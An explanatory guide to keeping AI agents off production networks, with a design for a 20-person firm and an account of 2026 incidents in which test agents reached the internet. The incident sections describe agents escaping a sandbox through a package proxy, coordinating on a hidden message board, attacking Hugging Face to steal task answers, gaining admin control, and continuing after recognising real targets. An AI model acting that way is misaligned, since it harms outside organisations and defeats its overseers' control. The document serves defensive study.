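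Grigorev's own changes were less thorough. He put the new website in its own Terraform project, turned on AWS's deletion protection, moved the state file to online storage and began exporting a nightly backup that does not depend on the database. He kept both websites in one AWS account to avoid extra work, so a state file in the wrong folder could still lead the agent to the live website. Deletion protection would probably save the database, but as he points out, anyone with sufficient rights can switch it off with a command. He told Rootly that he would use separate accounts if he had a team, but accepts the risk when working alone. That is reasonable for someone who now tests his backups every night, though setting up a second account would have taken little time compared with the day he lost.

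Credentials easily leak between environments. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an agent that was asked to change one field but dropped 87 tables, because the project's `.env` settings file pointed at the production database. Prisma told this story while promoting its own safeguards, but the mistake is common. The production password should not be on the development machine, and the production database should refuse connections from that machine even if somebody pastes the password in by accident.

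Somebody still has to put the agent's work into production. Grigorev learned to run live systems from a colleague who gave him access only to staging, a rehearsal copy of the service. The colleague moved Grigorev's finished work to production. The same arrangement suits an agent, which can write the Terraform files and leave a person to run `terraform plan` with the production credential, read the list of changes and apply them. Larger teams often have an automated pipeline apply changes once a person approves them. The pipeline then holds the production credential, so the agent must not be able to edit the pipeline's instructions or approve its own changes.

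Test data needs the same separation. Grigorev's backup script can also create a local copy of the database, which he finds convenient for experiments, but an agent on his laptop could then read real student submissions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises against exposing production data in test environments. It was published by nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and covers computers that control machinery, such as a power station's. An agent can usually test its code just as well on invented records.

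Each agent should also have its own identity, so that logs distinguish its actions from its owner's. This recommendation comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. To show the danger of shared trust, the paper describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because every request came from a trusted agent. The paper recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use agents well beyond these limits, so their practical problem is how to restrict what a mistake can affect.

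### Building a closed network

Separate credentials fail if someone copies a password to the wrong place. A closed network adds a second barrier, because an agent cannot use a password for a service it cannot reach. The seven parts below are in a sensible order for building a closed network, though a small organisation may not need all of them.

#### A separate segment

A segment is a part of a network whose traffic to other parts must pass through a firewall, which permits or blocks connections according to rules. An operator can give a segment its own cables and switches, or use a virtual network (VLAN), in which a single switch keeps several groups of machines apart.

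Traditionally, companies put one strong barrier between their whole network and the internet, and trusted whatever was inside. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025) describes that approach as no longer effective and recommends smaller zones that limit how far an intruder can spread. An AI agent on an office network is already inside the barrier, so an injected instruction can direct it to the file server or the accounts system without crossing any firewall.

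A separate network segment stops an agent from reaching production machines, but it does little to protect the machines within the segment from one another, because traffic between them normally bypasses the firewall. If ten agents share a segment and one installs malicious software, that software can attack the other nine. High-risk agents should therefore have their own segments. The firewall and switches also become valuable targets, so the operator must make sure nobody can open their settings pages from the agents' side.

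#### All egress refused by default

The firewall should let traffic leave the segment only for destinations on an allowlist. This stops the agent from sending files to an unapproved server or downloading hostile code from one.

A firewall that blocks traffic by default also breaks legitimate work, often with an error message that doesn't mention the firewall. Someone in a hurry may then permit all traffic "for now" and forget about it. Giving each exception an owner and an expiry date helps prevent this. The operator should also write separate rules for the two internet addressing systems, IPv4 and IPv6, since a firewall that blocks only one leaves the other open. In its industrial guidance, CISA recommends logging connections to AI systems and tracking outgoing data by machine and identity. These logs also show which exceptions nobody uses any more.

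#### Control of name lookups

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address. It sends the site's name to a server called a resolver, which forwards any name it cannot look up itself to other servers on the internet. The last server in the chain belongs to whoever owns the name, and it receives the name as the program wrote it. A program can therefore use a made-up name as a covert channel, in Lampson's sense, to send a small piece of data out of a network that blocks every other connection.

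To close the DNS route out of the network, the operator sets up an internal resolver that answers only for names on a fixed list and never forwards queries. The firewall blocks all other resolvers. On a small closed network, the list may have fewer than ten names, so a text file on each machine can replace the resolver.

The machines now rely on one resolver for addresses, so anyone who can change its list can send the agents to a false package server. The list therefore has to be read-only for the agents. Programs should also check each internal server's certificate, which would expose such a substitution.

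#### A model inside or a narrow route to a vendor

The operator has to host a model on the closed network or open a route to a vendor's service.

A local model lets the operator remove the internet connection and keeps every prompt in the building. But it needs expensive hardware and staff to maintain it, and models that anyone can download are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. A weaker model may make more mistakes, which matters if mistakes are the main danger. The server that runs the model also connects agents that are otherwise isolated, so it should accept only model requests and keep each agent's data separate.

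A remote model is cheaper to start with and easier to keep current, but the vendor may receive everything the agent reads. In its industrial guidance, CISA advises sending as little sensitive data as possible to models that others control, and finding out where the vendor stores data and whether it trains models on it. A foreign vendor may also have to obey its own government's orders. According to the same guidance, industrial readings that are normally short-lived can persist longer if a vendor trains a model on them.

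A remote model should be reachable only through a relay, a small server that accepts model requests from the agents and forwards them to one vendor. The relay can do several useful things:

- add the organisation's key to each request, so that the agents never have it
- refuse requests that carry any other key, because otherwise a hostile program could send stolen files to an attacker's account with the same vendor
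- limit spending and the size of requests
- search prompts for customer data and other material that should not leave.

The relay connects to both the closed network and the internet, so a flaw in it could give an agent a way out. A firewall on the relay's internet side should allow connections only to the vendor, so that an agent that took over the relay would gain much less. If the vendor's service shares its addresses with other websites, the relay may be able to reach those sites too, but this is still much better than giving it access to the whole internet.

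Some vendors also let a model search the web or run programs on the vendor's own computers. These features run outside the closed network, where its firewall cannot detect them, so an agent may still be able to use the web even if the network has no route to it. To prevent this, the operator has to switch the features off in the vendor account or have the relay reject requests that use them.

#### A package mirror that people fill

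Modern programs depend on hundreds of packages, components that other people publish online. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of these packages to the closed network.

Many organisations use a caching proxy instead. It looks like a mirror to the agent, but it fetches a missing package from the internet when the agent requests it. This is convenient, but it keeps a live connection between the agent and the outside. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test used a previously unknown flaw in such a proxy to reach the internet and then attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He would have human operators, or other agents outside the sandbox, receive the agent's requests and put the packages in a read-only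 location.

With this kind of mirror, exploiting a flaw in the package server no longer gives access to the internet, because the server has no route there. People can also catch fake packages with names similar to popular ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about this trick and recommend keeping a register of trusted components and permitting only approved versions. If agents download the packages, as Keirstead allows, those agents are exposed to hostile packages and need isolation too.

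The drawback is that an agent may stop work for an afternoon because one small package is missing. An outdated mirror also supplies software with known flaws, and reviewers can become careless when they have hundreds of packages to check. It is more practical to load all the packages a project already uses and their dependencies at once, then handle updates weekly and urgent security fixes the same day. Keirstead's word "unnecessary" is fair for a test with a fixed set of tools, but his method will be slow for a team that tries new packages every day.

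#### One-way transfer

A data diode physically lets data travel in only one direction. A common design uses an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't travel back even if the software is flawed. Keirstead describes putting a sandbox behind a diode as standard practice in high-security tests. Industry also uses diodes. A specialist quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Adapting NIST SP 800-82r3 to tackle complexity of cyber threats* says that *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), NIST's manual for industrial networks, includes them among useful components.

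A data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, must be set up to block the dangerous flow. Power station operators need to send readings out for analysis without letting anyone send commands in, so their diode points outwards. CISA and its partners recommend this pattern for AI in industry. The control network pushes data out to the AI system, which never gets a standing connection back into the network. On the way, the data stops in a staging area where staff can check what has passed.

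If an agent handles secrets, the diode should instead point inwards, so that software and documents can enter the network but nothing can leave. An outward diode would protect the network from intruders but still let the agent send out secrets. Some organisations install one diode in each direction, which restores a two-way connection, though one that is easier to monitor.

Diodes are awkward to use because ordinary network programs rely on a reply to confirm that data has arrived, and a diode blocks the reply. The sender needs special software that may transmit everything several times, and nobody on the sending side can tell whether a file arrived intact. A diode also rules out using a remote model, which needs traffic in both directions.

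A firewall can approximate a data diode by letting only one side start a connection. This costs almost nothing, but replies still travel back over each connection, so a compromised machine on the receiving side could use them to attack the sender. That risk may justify the price of a hardware diode for a power station, but most offices can manage with the firewall rule.

#### Administrator access from outside only

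Administrators should connect to the closed network from a separate zone, and the firewall should block every connection started from the agents' side. Administrators normally log in through a jump host, a well-protected computer that is the only permitted entrance. The industrial guidance recommends routing any new remote connection for an AI system through the organisation's existing jump host, so that a vendor's engineers do not get a separate route into the network.

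Keeping an agent off production networks prevents it from reaching the tools that control its own network, including the firewall settings, the virtual machine controls and the cloud account that hosts the network. A cloud firewall offers no protection against an agent whose credential lets it edit the firewall's rules.

Logs should also be under the administrators' control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to them. In their example, someone who isn't allowed to delete firewall logs asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the logs. The agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it to.

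Anyone who controls the jump host can enter every agent machine, so administrators should require two-factor login on it and update it promptly. They can also expose their own secrets, for instance by typing a production password on an agent machine or by using a login tool that makes their keys available there. They should use separate credentials that work only in the agents' zone.

### A design for a firm of 20 people

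Consider a firm that makes laboratory pumps. It has an office network with a file server and an accounts program, a workshop with two computer-controlled milling machines, and an online shop in a cloud account. Three developers want agents to work on the shop's code.

NIST does not yet offer a finished set of controls for keeping AI systems off production networks. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* plans separate sets for single agents and groups of agents, but by late October 2026 it listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".) The most suitable guidance for a firm this size is an older NIST paper, *Security Segmentation in a Small Manufacturing Environment* (Powell, Hoyt and colleagues, 2023), which sets out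 six steps that work here with one important change.

1. **List the assets.** The firm should include what people tend to forget, such as the office printer, the old computer that maintains the milling machines, and the developers' cloud logins.
2. **Group them into zones.** Powell and colleagues note that more zones reduce risk and fewer are easier to manage. This firm can manage five: office, workshop, administration, agents, and a small services zone for the model relay, package mirror and code server. The online shop stays in its own cloud account.
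3. **Rate the risk.** The paper rates a zone by what the business would lose if its assets failed or somebody altered them. By that measure the agents' zone is low-risk, because the firm could rebuild it in a day. But the danger of an agent lies mainly in what it might do to other zones, so the firm should treat this zone as hostile whatever it contains.
4. **Map the traffic.** A monitoring tool usually gives a truer picture than the firm's documents. It should run for long enough to catch monthly jobs, such as payroll.
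5. **Choose the controls.** The firewall blocks all traffic between zones except what the business needs.
6. **Draw the result.** A diagram or table makes it possible to check the firewall against the plan later.

For this firm, the rules for the new zones could be as follows:

| Connection | What the firewall permits |
|---|---|
| Agents to services | Model requests, reading packages, uploading code to a branch for review |
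| Agents to the office, workshop, administration, online shop or internet | Nothing |
| Relay to the internet | The model vendor's service only |
| Mirror and code server to the internet | Nothing |
| Administration to agents and services | Logins, collecting logs, loading packages |
| Agents or services to administration | Nothing |
| Workshop to services | Copies of machine readings, in connections that the workshop starts |

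The firm can build this with one business firewall, one workstation that runs each agent in its own virtual machine, and two or three small servers. The relay should not share a server with the mirror, because a flaw in the relay would then expose the packages too.

A remote model is probably the right choice. The shop's code is not especially secret, a capable local model would need expensive hardware, and nobody at the firm has time to maintain it. The firm keeps customer records out of the agents' zone and tests the shop with invented orders in a database inside the zone. It does not need a data diode, which would not work with the remote model anyway.

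The developers lose some convenience. When an agent needs a new package, a developer downloads it on a spare laptop that holds nothing else, checks it and loads it onto the mirror. When an agent changes the shop's Terraform files, a developer reviews the plan and applies it from the administration zone. A person also checks finished code before it goes to the shop. If the three developers find these steps too slow, it is better to simplify the package step, for example by loading a larger collection in advance, than to give the agents internet access.

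Later, the owner might want an agent to predict when the milling machines will need repair. The workshop can send vibration and temperature readings to the services zone every hour for the agent to read. The agent's advice goes to the mechanic, who decides what to do, and no connection leads from the services zone back to the machines. A milling machine can injure someone, and CISA and its partners say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings.

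Finally, the firm should label the cable that connects the agents' workstation to the network, so that anyone on the staff can unplug it in an emergency without knowing how to configure a firewall. In a notice of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the measures organisations should consider. A labelled cable is the cheapest way to do this for a single workstation.

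### The dispute over full disconnection

The firm's design leaves one route to the internet, and some researchers think that the most dangerous work should have none. After the Hugging Face attack, Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested disconnecting such tests from the internet entirely, according to *Has AI become too powerful?* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in on site, and should be able to turn off a model's network access manually (Gold, *What went wrong*). Her colleague Andrew Lohn compares test sites to biocontainment laboratories, from which a virus might escape.

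They point out that nobody can list all the flaws in a piece of software. According to Ji, neither OpenAI nor the company that made the software knew about the flaw the agents used. Every relay, mirror and firewall in the design above could also have an unknown flaw. If there is no connection, there is no flaw in it to exploit, and a person can pull a plug even when the software has failed. But someone still has to notice the problem in time, and OpenAI appears not to have detected the breach early enough to warn Hugging Face.

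There are three main objections to disconnecting everything.

OpenAI had left its agents limited network access so that they could install packages. The need for packages is the weakest objection to isolation, because people can copy them by hand to a mirror inside the closed network. This moves some of the risk to the files and storage devices people carry in, but a person can take their time inspecting those.

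Isolation makes testing harder. Engineers who have to travel to a data centre run fewer tests, and much of the industry works on rented cloud computers that nobody can simply unplug. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told CNN that companies have a strong incentive to skip security controls unless their competitors have them too. That incentive explains why a company might refuse to isolate its systems, but does not show that refusing is right. The difficulty also varies a great deal between companies. A company that develops models already has them on its own computers, so it can test the same model without the internet. The pump manufacturer would have to buy hardware and accept a weaker model.

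Some tasks require live websites, so an agent tested without them may look less capable than it is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently under evaluation, so an obviously artificial setting could give misleading results. Simulated companies and copies of websites on the closed network make tests somewhat more realistic, but they take work to build and are never complete.

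Lohn insists that companies should test models with lower guardrails, the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, so that people know in advance what future systems will be able to do. This is compatible with his comparison to biocontainment, because companies can run these tests without internet access. A model with lower guardrails may attempt things it would otherwise refuse, which is a good reason to restrict more tightly what it can reach over the network. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, thinks the risk is manageable but calls containment "a very hard research challenge", which becomes harder as models improve.

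Biology laboratories match their precautions to the danger of each microbe, which suggests a sensible compromise for testing AI systems. CISA and its partners recommend a similar approach in industrial settings. Testing should start on purpose-built test equipment, even if it is not very realistic, then move to more realistic systems that are still outside production. An AI system should go into production for further testing only after enough successful tests. An AI company could likewise test hacking ability on a disconnected network first, and add a connection only for a question that the disconnected test cannot answer, while someone who can cut the connection watches.

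The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because biologists who work with dangerous viruses must follow strict regulations, whereas CNN found no equivalent rules for containing AI agents in July 2026. Each company therefore decides for itself whether a test is dangerous enough to require disconnecting, while under pressure to finish it quickly. Wang's answer seems right for a test in which the agent is instructed to attack computers and has few guardrails, and inconvenience is a poor reason to leave a connection open during such a test. Three developers fixing an online shop can reasonably accept the risk of a connection restricted to one vendor, as long as the agents have no production credentials.

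## How isolated test environments leaked in 2026

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that an AI model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into another organisation's systems. The companies had believed that their tests had no internet access. In such a test, an agent has to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. For the test, the company usually switches off some of the safeguards used in its public products, because it can learn little about a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack.

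OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its agents found flaws in the one service they were allowed to use. In the Anthropic and Meta tests, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. Checking for open connections before the test would have helped Anthropic and Meta, but probably not OpenAI, whose containers had no direct connection.

### A permitted service that became a route out

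OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness. Each run had its own container inside a virtual machine. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through a server that it hosted.

The server ran JFrog's Artifactory as a caching proxy, so it had its own internet connection for fetching missing packages. Many containers shared the same login for this server, and agents could store files on it, so an agent in one run could leave a file for agents in other runs.

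For the test, OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, and with a reduced tendency to refuse. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that its reasoning monitors, which check the text a model produces before it acts, did not run on these tests either. OpenAI had to lower refusals to measure hacking ability, but it could have kept the monitors, since a monitor that only raises an alarm does not make the model any worse at hacking.

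#### Missed warnings

Training runs and tests used the same package server, and the first signs of trouble appeared during training. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on the package server | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
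| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took the server offline, withdrew its credentials and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | None; tests had resumed the day before |
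| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |

The clearest missed opportunity to stop the run was on 27 June. The responders had already worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, so the isolation had failed, whether or not any harm had followed. Someone on call who has to decide whether to stop a run weighs the certain loss of work against a danger that may turn out to be nothing. That decision is easier to make in advance, with a written rule that a run stops whenever its isolation fails.

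In July, OpenAI dealt with the flaws it knew about by removing the shared login from new runs, blocking the vulnerable parts of the server and restricting the requests that agents could make. But the rebuilt server still had its own internet connection. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, so someone checking quickly might have thought the repairs had worked. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July an agent reached the internet through the server again. A package mirror filled by hand would have removed this route.

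Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June, before the attack, therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word. Its admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but it may not have found or mentioned every warning.

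A leak during training also affects the model itself. OpenAI found that some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and that agents sometimes earned a reward by probing the systems around them instead. This probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. Isolation therefore matters during training even when there is nothing valuable nearby to steal, because a model that gets around it may learn to look for other ways to do so.

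#### The barriers that failed and the one that held

On 9 July, agents in two separate runs gained full control of the virtual machines hosting their containers. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent got out through the package server.

By then, the container and the virtual machine's internal restrictions had failed, but the firewall rules still worked. This is a good reason to enforce network rules outside the agent's machine, where the agent cannot change them even if it controls the whole machine. The weak point was the exception to those rules, so each permitted service needs as much scrutiny as the firewall.

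#### What the agents reached

The agents inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts datasets as well as software, might hold the solutions to their tasks. They used login credentials that some of its users had accidentally made public, and exploited previously unknown flaws in the systems that process uploaded datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production server. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent opened a proposal to change a private repository, but nothing from it reached the live service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and reports that the software the company distributes was clean.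 *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days and identifies five datasets as the customer content the agents reached.

The agents also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

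The agents also attacked OpenAI. By 19 July they had administrator control of a cluster of research machines, though OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products. Two routine maintenance failures contributed. One machine was running a version of Linux with a publicly known flaw that an update might have fixed. Agents in a later run, which used a different model, also found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to become administrators again. Giving each run a fresh environment would not have prevented this, because the leftover files were on a shared server outside that environment. The operator also has to wipe or replace the shared services and issue new keys.

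#### How long it took to notice

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, from a combination of alarms in its monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious alarms from routine ones. It publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected.

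On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to its own agents. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack, which was how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the package server and twelve days after they regained access following the repairs.

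OpenAI believes its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents described what they were doing quite openly. However, OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring used in its review, so the next one may be harder to catch.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to running GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Anyone who runs high-risk agents should have a suitable local model ready in advance.

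#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine, and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. Its longer-term plan includes two independent layers of network restrictions, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster, with controls that stop programs inside from changing either.

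OpenAI also now expects responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools during tests or reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the affected family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type. A smaller organisation could manage with an up-to-date list of running agents and the machines they run on.

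The new design leaves one opening, because high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages if their task needs it. In May, agents used an earlier version of that service to write to outside websites. OpenAI has since added controls, but the design still depends on a permitted service having no serious flaw.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The intruders had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the company also arranged for serious alarms to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

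### Isolation that was never in place

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

All six took place in, or involved, test environments supplied by Irregular, a company that Anthropic pays to help run such tests. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

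- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target in four runs and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs its reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a hostile package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
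- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside addresses after failing to reach its target, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning concluded that the company was real.

The methods were basic and included exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to reach the internet, while Claude used an ordinary connection.

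The shared name was an easy mistake to make, but Irregular could easily have avoided it by giving its invented company a web address that was certain to be unused. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in `.test` and `.example`. Nobody can register them, so a program that looks one up on the internet will not find a real company. These addresses look artificial, which could affect how a model behaves. A tester who wants more realism can register an ordinary address for the exercise and keep control of it. Neither kind of address would have prevented the other two breaches, which did not depend on the target's name.

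The earliest breach dates from April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests, or watching the logs during them, would have exposed the problem sooner. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously.

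#### Meta and the term "sandbox escape"

Meta disclosed a similar breach in the first week of August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. It had been told to hack something but hit a real company instead of the test targets, according to Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems.

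Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that it did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The barrier to the internet was missing, so the model could use the connection it had without having to get past anything.

The distinction is accurate, and it matters for choosing a remedy. A stronger sandbox does not help if someone leaves its network open, but a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic by default does. The distinction also makes the incident weak evidence about how well Meta's model could defeat a working barrier. But it makes no difference to the company the model attacked, and it conveniently makes the failure sound minor, although an open connection is the more basic mistake. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called such misconfigurations unacceptable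 when the stakes are this high and asked for federal testing standards and disclosure requirements.

Meta's first statement was too brief to show how long the breach went unnoticed or what Meta would change. A spokesperson promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

The Meta case also shows that when several AI companies use the same outside tester, one wrong assumption about the tester's network can affect them all. Customers should therefore check the connection from inside the tester's environment instead of relying on a description of it. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities, let models act beyond the intended boundaries.

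### Later incidents at OpenAI

According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on name lookups on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described an internal OpenAI model that tried other ways to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed.

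Neither report suggests that the July flaws had returned. When a connection fails, an agent may try something else, as it does when any command fails. A proxy is likely to break eventually, so an operator should make sure that the agent has no network access when it does.

### Whether the models did what the tests asked

Some of those involved argue that the models were only following instructions. According to Anthropic, none of its models pursued a goal of its own. Each model's task was to attack an outside system, with no limits on where it could look for the flag, and each had been told that it had no internet access. Anthropic therefore considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than a training failure. Fortune (2026) similarly interprets the OpenAI case as models just completing a task, and quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to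 break things".

This is a good argument for the early part of the Anthropic runs. A human contestant who had been told that everything within reach was part of a game might also have attacked the wrong company. The argument is much weaker once the evidence suggested that the targets were not part of a game. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the systems were real. Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year 2026. It also looked for a phone number to set up the accounts it needed, and for money to pay for one. Anthropic agrees that going this far fell short of how it wants Claude to behave.

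The argument fits the OpenAI case poorly. The agents' task was to exploit a particular piece of software, and stealing the answers from another company was a way to avoid doing that. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then continued because of the goal. Other agents found the message board and declined to take part, so the task could be understood as excluding the attack. OpenAI describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks.

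The design of the test made matters worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

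Instructions affect how often this happens. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had defined which systems were in scope. So it is worth telling an agent what it may attack, allowing it to give up on an impossible task, and asking it to stop and report if it finds an internet connection. The prompt should not promise isolation that nobody has checked, because Claude relied on such a promise when it treated real companies as fictional.

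But a hundredfold reduction is not enough for someone who runs thousands of tests, each of which could harm an outside company. OpenAI also measured that reduction on only one test, under the conditions it tried. Whether a model disobeyed or misunderstood matters less to an operator than to the people who train the model, because a working barrier would have protected the outside companies either way.

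### Failures, causes and preventing measures

Some of the measures below are changes that the companies have adopted. The others follow from the network design described earlier.

| Failure | Cause | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server | The server had its own internet connection, and flaws that nobody knew about | A package mirror that people fill, with no route to the internet |
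| Agents in separate runs worked together | A shared login and storage that every run could write to | Read-only packages and separate credentials for each run |
| The run continued after the June alert | Staff had to judge the danger case by case | A rule that the run stops unless someone shows the alarm to be false |
| Agents got out again after the July repairs | OpenAI blocked the known flaws but kept the connection | Removing the connection before restarting the tests |
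| A later run regained administrator rights | Earlier agents had left working keys in shared storage | New keys and clean storage after every suspected breach |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models had open internet access | A misconfigured test environment | Blocking outgoing traffic by default, and checking from inside before the test |
| Claude attacked a real company with a fictional target's name | The tester chose a web address already in use | A reserved address, or one that the tester owns |
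| Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months | Nobody reviewed the logs closely enough | An alarm for any connection to an outside address |
| An OpenAI agent got past a name-lookup filter in September | The filter did not stop every route out | A resolver that never forwards lookups, behind a firewall that blocks all other routes |
| An OpenAI model looked for another route when its proxy failed | The agent could still send traffic to other services | A firewall that permits nothing except the proxy |

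It is hard to calculate a meaningful failure rate from these cases. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but a run could only fail in this way if its internet connection was open, and the total does not show how many were. If only a few hundred were open, Claude misused them far more often than that. Four of the six runs also used the same scenario with the same unlucky name, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate failures.

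The number of breaches is also uncertain. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic searched for breaches only because OpenAI had disclosed one. Hugging Face had been the first to detect the OpenAI breach, and if it had missed the attack, some of the other cases might still be unknown. Companies that search their old records and publish what they find will appear to have worse isolation than companies that never look.

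Finally, these tests do not represent ordinary use. The agents had instructions to hack, reduced safeguards and sometimes far more computing time than a customer would get. Even an accurate failure rate for such tests would be a poor guide to how an agent behaves during ordinary work, such as fixing an online shop.

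## Bringing files and results out of isolation

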